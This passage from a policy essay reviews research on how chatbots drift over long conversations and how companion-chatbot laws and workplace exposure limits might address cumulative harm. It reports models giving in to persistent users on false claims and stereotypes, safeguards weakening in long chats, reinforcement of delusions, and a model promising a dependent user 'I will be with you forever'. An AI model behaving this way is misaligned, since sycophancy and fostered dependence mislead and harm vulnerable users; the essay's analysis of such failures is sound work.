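Simulated users, which are language models playing a person, then tested the models over many turns. In conversations of up to 15 turns about coding or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Models that were further from the assistant end after one turn tended to give more harmful answers on the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one conversation, a simulated user resolved never to talk to anyone else, and Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever".

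But the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position and only 10% of the variation in its change from the previous reply. Some of the apparent gradual drift may therefore be a response to users who say more emotional things as they go on. A tester can distinguish drift from this response by asking the same question early and late in the conversation. The movement is also reversible, since practical questions moved Qwen back toward the assistant end.

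Lu and colleagues could also prevent the movement by setting a floor, τ, on the model's position. At chosen layers of the model, they replaced the internal activity h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. Above the floor the second term is zero and nothing changes. Below it, the formula lifts the position to τ. This cut harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. As the researchers note, none of the three was a frontier model.

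In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on text from a long, real coding session. They copied the session at several points and asked an unrelated question in each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of the 23 models were at least 0.3 points less assistant-like after the real session than after the filler, so length alone can't explain the change. The drift often appeared by the first measurement and did not build steadily.

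This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found little drift in coding. However, Lu and colleagues measured models during coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. Naming Python as a favorite language is harmless, so a regulator shouldn't treat every departure from the default character as a safety failure.

### Agreement under repeated pressure

Developers commonly train chatbots to produce the kinds of replies that people rate highly. People often like to hear that they are right, so this training can favor agreement.

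*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot responds to a stubborn user by having a simulated user disagree with it for up to 25 turns. The user insisted on either a false factual claim or a stereotype, with 100 test questions of each kind. The researchers counted a conversation as a collapse once the chatbot asserted the claim or stereotype in its own voice as a general truth.

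| Model | False claims: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include a few conversations (2% to 8%) in which the model had the facts wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the grader and may have favored its own replies, though a human who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88 of them.

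These totals can only go up, because a conversation that has collapsed stays counted. If a model had a constant 3% chance of giving in at each turn, 14% of conversations would collapse by turn 5 and 53% by turn 25, with no drift. On false claims, GPT-5.6 Terra roughly fits this pattern. Of the 75 conversations that had not collapsed by turn 5, 20 did so in the next five turns, and of the 42 left after turn 20, 7 collapsed in the last five. Gemini 3.1 Pro did become more likely to give in, with 42 of its remaining 49 conversations collapsing between turns 6 and 10. The benchmark is good evidence that persistence often works, but only weak evidence that most of these models become more likely to give in at each turn as a conversation goes on.

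Counting collapses also misses a chatbot that gives way by degrees without changing sides, an objection that *FIGS* (2026) raises against an earlier benchmark.

The models mostly hadn't lost track of the facts. Tang and colleagues read the reasoning that some models write before replying, and it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and type of question. Models weakened their position after 44.3% of emotional appeals and 20.0% of appeals to logic. This difference is worrying for companion chatbots.

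Tang and colleagues think the models resisted stereotypes better because safety training explicitly penalizes endorsing them, while no similar training teaches a model to stand by a fact. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate training as the cause. They tested a model without conversational training, but it often repeated one fixed reply, so its results can't serve as a comparison.

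### Longer histories in risky conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of conversation history while keeping the recent messages the same. They used chat logs from 18 of the users in their earlier study of delusional conversations. A model read up to 20 messages and answered the user's latest one. The researchers then added earlier messages from the same conversation and had the model answer the same message again.

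With 350 extra messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This may be partly because the extra messages contained more bad replies for the chatbot to imitate. Even after adjustment for this, each 100 extra messages raised relationship-building behavior, such as romantic affection, by about 6 percentage points and delusional behavior by about 4. There was no clear effect on sycophancy. The extra messages also contained more of the user's own troubled writing, so these results may not apply to long chats in general.

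In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models with a simulated user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. They scored each reply separately, so the share of safe replies could have risen again later in the conversation, whereas a running total of collapses can't fall. Depending on the model and which of two goals the user pursued, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% at turn 6 and 15% to 44% at turn 51. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length itself caused the decline, since the user's persistence and the model's earlier concessions also built up as the conversation grew longer.

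### Memory between sessions

Starting a new session removes the old messages from the context, but a memory system can bring back some of their content. It typically extracts short notes from old conversations and inserts those that seem relevant into the new context. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and found that they may increase sycophancy.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) compared models' answers with and without context from two weeks of real use by 38 people. Memory profiles, which summarize what a system has learned about a user, were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic text that had nothing to do with the user, so personal knowledge can't fully explain the change.

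Laboratory tests may also look too favorable because they lack memory. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on their logs, most of which originally came from GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behavior, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. They suggest that the original product may have had memory or other instructions that their test lacked. But they had also chosen those conversations because they were harmful, and unusually bad conversations tend to go better when rerun, even under the same conditions.

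### What OpenAI has acknowledged

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards. The company soon announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

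In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, on a test set chosen to be difficult. "Reliable" here means that the models complied with OpenAI's own description of good behavior. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

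In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It also introduced safety summaries, short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. With these changes, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. These percentages don't show how often the chatbot still fails, and the May work did not cover emotional dependence.

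Outside researchers have since found that the problem persists in at least one newer OpenAI model. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behavior and discouraged violence less often as the conversation history grew. That test used the model without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, so it doesn't directly contradict the company's figures.

### Models that hold steady

Chatbots do not always get worse as a conversation grows longer. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Three Claude 4.5 models treated the situation as a mental health problem by day 6, settled on that view by day 10 and held it for 21 to 26 of the 30 days. Four others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never settled on that view. Each model had only one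 run, but the user's messages were identical, so the large differences must come mainly from the models.

The chatbots that identified the problem didn't all give the same advice. Two versions of GPT-5.1 also identified it eventually but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also studied replies to delusional beliefs, at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. PC Gamer reported that Nicholls called reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure". *Lost in Delusion* (2026) likewise found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed safe with deluded users while smaller open models did not, although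 Haiku was more dismissive.

In SPINE, the models that best resisted pressure were also more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving it up.

### What an operator can change

A legal duty makes sense only for causes that an operator can do something about.

| Cause | What the operator can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training that favors agreement | Retrain the model or choose another | An operator that licenses a model may be unable to retrain it |
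| Instructions that lose their hold | Repeat them during the conversation | The evidence comes from word limits and personas, not dependence |
| The chatbot's earlier replies | Shorten the context or start a new session | Useful warnings may disappear too |
| Stored memory | Choose what to keep and for how long | Some memories protect the user |
| The user's messages | Nothing directly, but it can change how the chatbot responds | Users in distress may need long conversations |

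Shortening a conversation's history has mixed effects, so context length is harder to regulate than it looks. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often do about as well with a shortened history as with the full one. But *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found that deleting a model's replies often hurt performance where those replies had restated a safety condition. Automatic summarizing, which coding tools use for long sessions, did not reliably undo drift in the sessions Ding and colleagues studied. Inserting one short reminder of the assistant's role worked on nearly every model they measured, though their control tests suggest that other interruptions might have worked too.

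A required session reset would do little if the memory system then restored the same user profile. A reset that erased everything would run into the problem Roeingh raised and lose the warnings too. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries separate from ordinary personalization, so an operator can evidently keep a warning without keeping everything that makes the chatbot more agreeable.

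## What do today's laws say about behavior over time?

New York enacted the first American law on companion chatbots in 2025 (Pluribus News, *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*), before most of the research described above existed. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws by September 1, 2026. Later that month, the European Commission proposed rules for the whole EU.

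Lawmakers have mostly regulated things that are easier to observe or describe than behavior over time, such as session length, message content, a chatbot's capabilities, or a design's likely effects, instead of regulating that behavior directly.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main provision on behavior over time |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Recurring reminders that the user is not talking to a human |
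| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A reminder every three hours for known minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Hourly notices for minors, and "reasonable measures" against "manipulative engagement techniques" |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Takes effect in 2027 | "Additional intervention" for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Takes effect in 2027 | No companion for minors if it foreseeably "is capable of" listed harms |
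| New York S9051B | Signed October 28, 2026, not yet in force | No "Unsafe AI Companion Features" for minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Has applied since February 2025 | No manipulation or exploitation that causes or is likely to cause "significant harm" |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | No simulated relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors |

The KIDS Act is still far from final. The European Commission took comments until November 26, 2026, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can rewrite any part of the act.

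### Timers and reminders

New York's 2025 law requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the House passed, sets the interval at three hours for adults and one hour for minors.

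The legislators mainly worried that users would mistake the chatbot for a person or treat it like one. Washington's bill contains a finding that AI companions may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors. Senator Kristen Gonzalez said New York's reminders would protect vulnerable users from the risks of relying on a digital companion instead of real people they can trust, Pluribus News reported.

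These are the easiest provisions to enforce. A regulator can check compliance from a record of when each session began and ended and when the notice appeared, without reading any messages. Under the provisions for minors, the regulator would also need to show that the operator knew the user's age or, in Washington, aimed the chatbot at minors. The main dispute would probably be over what interrupts a session. Washington's bill counts hours of "continued interaction" for adults and "continuous interaction" for minors but defines neither term, so it's unclear whether a twenty-minute dinner break restarts the clock.

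But a timer measures one session at a time. If a session lasts T hours and the law requires a notice at the start and every h hours afterward, the user sees

N = 1 + ⌊T/h⌋

notices, where ⌊T/h⌋ is T/h rounded down. Suppose the lonely child talks to the companion for half an hour every evening. Over ninety evenings this adds up to 45 hours, but even under Washington's hourly rule T/h is only 0.5, so the child sees the opening notice each evening and nothing more. A teenager who spends a single three-hour evening writing a story with the same chatbot sees four notices. The rule is stricter on the teenager, whose use may be perfectly healthy. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial would not have triggered an hourly notice in a typical session.

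Most of these notices also would not reduce drift. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the reminder that countered drift was part of the model's input. But an operator can satisfy Washington's rule with a banner that appears only on the user's screen.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took a broader approach in its draft rules on human-like interactive services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft included a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required operators to assess how dependent users were, to intervene when they found addiction, and to remind users who showed signs of excessive dependence that the content came from an AI. The duties tied to dependence could protect a lonely child who relies more and more on a chatbot, even if each evening's session is short. However, they require the operator to monitor children's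 emotional state, and a regulator would have to prove that the operator recognized the dependence or should have. Any final rules may word these duties differently.

### Lists of banned messages

For minors, Washington's bill requires operators not only to interrupt conversations but also to take "reasonable measures" to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques", defined as those that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The bill's eight examples include prompting the user to return for companionship, giving excessive praise to foster attachment, mimicking a romantic partner, discouraging breaks, and encouraging a minor to keep things from parents.

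The lonely child's chatbot sends three kinds of message, and the list covers some more clearly than others. An invitation to come back and talk clearly matches "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support". The bill also names simulated loneliness and abandonment, but only when the chatbot expresses these feelings as a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account. If the chatbot waits until the next day to tell the child that it missed them, that example doesn't apply, though the message could still fall under another example or the general definition. A promise to stay available doesn't clearly match anything on the list.

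The list would therefore catch this pattern, but mainly because of the invitations. If the operator removed them and kept everything else, the child might become just as dependent, but the case would be much weaker.

Even a clear match would not prove a violation, because Washington's bill requires reasonable measures, not perfect results. The state would have to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate. A single stray invitation would be poor evidence of that, but the same invitation sent to thousands of children every evening would be strong evidence. Repetition therefore matters under the bill, although the bill never mentions it, because repeated invitations show that the operator failed to prevent something it could have noticed.

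Some of the examples also depend on purpose. Praise counts if it is excessive and "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". An internal memo proposing more flattery to lengthen sessions would prove that purpose. But flattery can also be a by-product of ordinary training, and the operator may then never have designed it for either purpose. The wording also does not cover escalation itself. A chatbot whose praise grew stronger over fifty turns would breach it only once the praise became excessive.

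Oregon's SB 1546 contains something much closer to a conversation-level rule. According to Tobey and colleagues, operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further when a user keeps expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm after receiving crisis resources. A regulator has to establish an order of events:

1. The user expressed suicidal thoughts.
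2. The chatbot referred the user to help.
3. The user expressed such thoughts again.
4. The chatbot did, or did not do, something more.

No single turn can show a breach. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe warning signs. These provisions would not help the lonely child, who has not mentioned self-harm, but they show that a legislature can regulate a sequence if it can name the event that starts it. Suicidal language is a much clearer starting event than growing reliance. Regulators would still need clinicians to explain what good practice required.

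New York's newer law, S9051B, bans more. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the features it prohibits for users under 18 include outputs that suggest the AI is human, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer the AI's own opinions or emotional appeals, or "engage in flattery or sycophancy". It also bans encouraging children to keep conversations secret or to avoid trusted adults, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for the bill. Hoodline (2026) reported before the signing that the bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law, which would be late April 2027.

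The lonely child's chatbot would probably violate this law on the second day, because a program that says it missed someone implies a relationship. The regulator would not need months of transcripts or evidence that the child became dependent. New York in effect addresses harm that builds up over time by banning the kinds of messages that contribute to it, treating each as unsafe by itself. The law therefore also forbids messages that would be harmless if a child received them once, and perhaps some that would do no harm at all, such as a chatbot telling a student "I think your second paragraph is stronger," which frames feedback as a personal opinion.

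### Testing what a chatbot is capable of

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's SB 5 instead forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The list of these interactions is longer than in the other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

A regulator could prove a breach without finding a harmed child. A tester could hold a 200-turn conversation, record the listed behavior at turn 180 and argue that the operator should have foreseen it. The test is better suited to drift than a list of banned messages combined with "reasonable measures", because it depends on what the chatbot does rather than on the operator's efforts. It also covers failures that appear only late in a conversation, if somebody tests for long enough.

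The difficulty is that almost any chatbot is capable of almost anything. If a chatbot misbehaves in a share p of its conversations, the probability of at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

assuming that failures are independent. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 100 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while a service that hosts 50,000 conversations has a 99.3% chance of producing one. On a literal reading the chatbot is plainly capable of the behavior, although most testers would never see it.

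The words "reasonably foreseeable" have to rule out such cases. That standard would be easier to meet for well-documented weaknesses, such as the fading of safeguards in long interactions that OpenAI has acknowledged, or the tendency to give in to a persistent user that Tang and colleagues measured. An operator could hardly call either a surprise, but a strange reply that nobody had reported would be harder to call foreseeable.

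SB 5 would apply to the lonely child's companion only if the interaction matches something on the list. Regular conversations about a child's loneliness might come close to offering mental health services, but a lawyer for the operator would argue that speaking kindly to a child isn't therapy. The capability test is better at detecting rare or late behavior, but it still requires a definition of that behavior.

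### Asking what a design is likely to do

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would create one. It would cover general conversational chatbots as well as companions, and would require providers to avoid features and behaviors that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, adds that providers would have to evaluate risks before putting their systems on the market and keep monitoring afterward. Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring.

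Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said at the launch that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which would lower the risk of emotional dependence, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

This standard describes the lonely child's situation better than any of the American laws. It covers the combination of memory, warmth and invitations, so a company could not comply just by rewording one message. Because the standard covers likely dependence, a regulator could act before a particular child became dependent. The regulator would still have to prove that the product simulates a relationship in a way likely to create dependence.

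Much depends on what "likely" means. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 adults given a relationship-seeking chatbot, one more will show an early sign of dependency, an added risk of about 4.3 percentage points per person. That is far too low if "likely" means that a typical user will probably become dependent. If it means that the design will probably create dependencies somewhere among its users, the same figure implies about 43,000 cases for every million people. The plural "dependencies" may favor the second reading, which also makes more sense for a mass product. However, the trial did not include children, and the sign it measured, growing sadness at parting from a chatbot even as one likes it less, may never develop into dependence.

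Roeingh points to two further difficulties. First, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so a provider cannot make one prediction for all minors. Second, a chatbot that never calls itself a friend can still feel like one if it is consistently empathic and agreeable. Such behavior can come from training, which Article 14 does not expressly address, though its term "system behaviors" might be broad enough to cover the result of training.

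The proposed KIDS Act would reduce what a regulator must prove about a user's age. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the duties apply by default unless the provider has used age assurance to establish that the user is over 18. Washington's regulator must show that the operator knew the user was a minor or directed the chatbot at minors, which gives an operator that never asks about age some protection that it would not have under the KIDS Act.

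Until the proposal becomes law, the closest EU provision is the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the AI Act, which also protects adults. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, described the ban in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* as covering purposefully manipulative techniques that could "materially distort behavior and cause significant harm". Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to prove that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique, that this appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person then took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that the decision caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

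That works for a chatbot that talks somebody into a ruinous purchase, but the lonely child never makes a decision of that kind. The child makes ninety small choices to open the app instead of calling a friend, and the chatbot may not have deceived the child about any of them.

Article 5(1)(b) is a better fit. It bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where this materially distorts behavior and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require proof of an impaired decision. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes harms that "may be accumulated over time", which gives a regulator good reason to add up the harm from the ninety evenings. According to *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, a page from the children's rights charity 5Rights, the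 Commission's guidelines also flag chatbots that mimic human interaction as particularly harmful to children because they can foster emotional dependencies. Recitals and guidelines help interpret the ban, but its conditions must still be met.

"Significant harm" remains the hardest condition to meet. The trials so far have found higher attachment but no detectable damage to average health, so a regulator would need evidence about the particular product or the children who used it. A heading in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the consumer group BEUC, refers to the AI Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependencies. That seems about right for a case like the lonely child's. The Act allows a regulator to count accumulated harm, but the regulator must first show that the harm is serious.

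### Should a companion forget what a child told it?

A second, much more specific rule in Article 14 of the KIDS Act would by default bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier interactions, or analysis of them, in later conversations. According to Roeingh, the reason given in the proposal's recital 32 is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

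The lonely child's companion chatbot would break this rule almost immediately, if the child mentioned loneliness on Monday and the chatbot brought it up on Tuesday. The two transcripts would prove that it used earlier information, and the regulator wouldn't have to show that anyone became attached. The restriction is therefore far easier to enforce than the ban on designs "likely to create emotional dependencies", at least against chatbots that mention what they remember. If a stored profile had only made a chatbot more agreeable, the violation would be harder to detect, and the regulator might need the operator's records to prove it.

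It is less clear how much dependence the rule would prevent. Memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though it was associated with more agreement in Jain and Park's tests. A companion without memory could still be very warm every evening. The restriction also depends on what counts as a later conversation. If a child keeps one chat open for three months, an operator might argue that it is a single conversation and that the rule never applied. The final law would need to rule out that argument.

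The main objection, from Roeingh, is that forgetting also removes warning signs. A chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts might miss the meaning of a cheerful message the next day about giving away a favorite toy. Oregon's duty has the same weakness if "continues to express" covers more than one session, because the chatbot can then comply only if some information from the earlier session is kept.

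The KIDS Act makes an exception for information necessary for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries suggest that this is workable. An operator could keep a temporary note that a child had talked about self-harm and discard details about the child's favorite songs and quarrels with friends.

Loneliness is a harder case because it could be a warning sign, so an operator might claim that it had to remember a child's loneliness for safety. A regulator could respond by looking at how the chatbot used that information. Suggesting that the child talk to a parent serves safety, whereas saying "I missed you, were you lonely today?" looks like companionship. That distinction is easier to apply than a general test of whether the information was sensitive, though the regulator would need access to what the operator stored as well as to the messages.

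### Vagueness and overreach

Critics object that these laws are too vague for operators to know what is prohibited. "Excessive praise", "sycophancy" and "likely to create emotional dependencies" all lack an obvious threshold, and researchers use "sycophancy" for several different behaviors. An operator unsure of the limit may be overcautious, for instance by making its chatbot curt with every teenager or by barring minors. It is also hard to punish a company fairly for exceeding a limit that was never defined.

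*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C., urges lawmakers to write clear definitions but not to regulate time limits or "scapegoat sycophancy". It argues that the response to long hours and one-sided emotional attachments should start with parents, because parental controls, unlike a general ban, can reflect differences between families. The evidence supports ITIF on time limits for now, since no study establishes a harmful number of hours. Its case on sycophancy is weaker, because the three-week trial found a small loss of social satisfaction, which is a reason to keep the subject open.

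Parental controls also depend on parents knowing what their children do. In a YouGov survey of French families that Galissaire describes, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to guide their children's use. Galissaire concludes that companies should bear the main responsibility, although the KIDS Act relies on parental tools to control access for children under 13.

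The sharpest complaint about overreach concerns S9051B. New York's Business Council objected that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064 on the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of harms listed in the bill, and Newsom similarly feared that it might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether. Connecticut has since adopted a test much like the one in AB 1064.

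Supporters of S9051B thought the danger justified a broad ban. More than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project. Supporters can also argue that a narrow list invites operators to find new phrases with the same effect, and that requiring proof of dependence means waiting until children are dependent. Broad bans on specific chatbot behaviors avoid both problems, but they are easier to defend when the behavior has little value to a child, such as pleading with them not to leave, than when it is as ordinary as expressing an opinion.

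In *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, Zarkos (2026) proposes a middle position of regulating features that may reduce young people's agency or foster emotional dependency, without treating every emotionally meaningful conversation as harmful. The KIDS Act is an attempt at this, since it does not ban emotional engagement. New York's ban on implying a relationship allows much less emotional engagement.

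Some laws may also be too narrow. Washington's bill covers only systems "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", and it excludes many business and video game chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* argues that the type of product matters less than the conversation, because drift can happen in any assistant that a teenager talks to for long enough. Its example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. He reportedly began by using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it over several months, and safeguards that worked early in a session appeared to fail later. The definitions in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska reduce this problem by covering any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

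Clear duties matter more when a law covers more companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, welcomes Article 14 in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) but asks for protections that are "clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice". Regulators can add some of that clarity after a law passes. Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules under that state's law, and the EU has done something similar for online platforms.

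Since 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors, which is a very open-ended standard. Galissaire recounts that the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty in July 2025, and that the KIDS Act would turn some of them into binding rules. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would bar social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive use through specific features, including notifications that pull minors back and rewards they lose if they stay away. The Commission could do the same for chatbots once researchers know more about which features create dependence.

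## How do other fields limit cumulative exposure?

American workplace rules on noise, radiation and truck drivers' hours limit total exposure because harm can build up. An hour beside a loud machine may do no noticeable damage to a worker's hearing, but years of such hours can. A regulator who could limit a user's total exposure to a chatbot would not have to decide which message harmed the user.

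### Noise at work

The American noise rule, 29 CFR 1910.95, sets how long a worker may spend each day at each sound level. It measures sound in dBA, which are decibels adjusted to reflect human hearing. The table in the eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations) allows eight hours at 90 dBA, four at 95 and two at 100. Every extra 5 dBA halves the time, so the hours allowed at level L are

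T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5).

Most workers hear several levels in one shift. The rule therefore divides the time spent at each level by the time allowed there, and adds up the fractions:

D = 100 × Σ(C/T),

where C is the number of hours at a level and T the number allowed at it. A dose, D, above 100% exceeds the limit. Suppose a worker spends four hours at 95 dBA, where the table allows four, and four hours at 90 dBA, where it allows eight. The dose is

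D = 100 × (4/4 + 4/8) = 150%.

Either half of that shift would have been lawful by itself, but together they exceeded the limit. A conversation-level rule similarly has to consider messages together. But a sum ignores order, so the worker's dose would be the same if the quieter half came first. A dose limit could therefore cover repetition, such as ninety evenings of invitations to talk, but it could not detect drift or escalating validation.

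The employer's duties begin at a dose of 50%, well below the limit. This dose, called the action level, equals an average of 85 dBA over eight hours. An employer who has reason to think a worker may reach this level must start measuring exposure. The employer must give workers at or above it their results and free hearing tests, starting with a baseline test and continuing at least once a year.

The employer then compares each worker's hearing with their baseline. If a worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels or more at three specified frequencies in either ear, the employer must tell the worker in writing within 21 days. The employer must also provide or refit hearing protection, unless a physician finds that work neither caused nor aggravated the change. An employer whose workers average a 60% dose is within the limit but still breaks the rule if it never tests their hearing.

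### Radiation at work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits most adult workers to 5 rem of radiation a year. A rem is a unit of dose that accounts for the type of radiation and, for whole-body doses, the organs exposed. The eCFR's *Occupational Dose Limits* sets the limit for workers under 18 at a tenth of the adult limit.

Employers must give personal monitoring devices to adults who are likely to exceed 10% of the annual limit from radiation sources outside the body, according to the eCFR's monitoring provisions. Doses from earlier jobs count toward the same limit, so a worker who received 2 rem at one plant this year may receive only 3 more at the next. When an employer cannot obtain earlier records, the eCFR's *Determination of prior occupational dose* requires it to subtract 1.25 rem, a quarter of the annual limit, from the year's allowance for each missing quarter in which the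 worker might have been exposed. An employer therefore can't gain room for more exposure by losing earlier records.

The limit does not mark a dose known to be safe. When the NRC last overhauled these rules, in 1991, it assumed that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no threshold below which the risk is zero. If β is the added risk of fatal cancer per rem and r is the highest risk a regulator will accept, a simplified version of the calculation is

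D_max = r / β.

The NRC says it set its limit so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. Studies of atomic bomb survivors and other groups support the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, down to about 100 milligrays. For gamma rays, that is about 10 rem, or twice the annual limit. Below that dose, the extra cancers are hard to detect, partly because about 20% of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers anyway.

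If every bit of radiation adds some risk, doses below the limit are still worth reducing. As of July 2026, the eCFR's *Radiation protection programs* also required employers to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), as far as practical. That month the NRC proposed to remove this principle. It argued that ALARA left unclear when an employer had done enough, and that inspectors could enforce it selectively or inconsistently. "We're just removing the ambiguity," the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Under the proposal, precautions would instead become stricter as doses reached specified levels.

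The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* counters that no level of exposure is safe. The NRC has not disproved this and still considers the linear model the best available. In 2021 it defended ALARA, explaining that the rule required employers to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose. The science gives some reason to reduce doses below the limit, but the NRC has a point about enforcement. Washington's requirement of "reasonable measures" against manipulative chatbot techniques could lead to the same argument over how much is enough.

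### Truck drivers' hours

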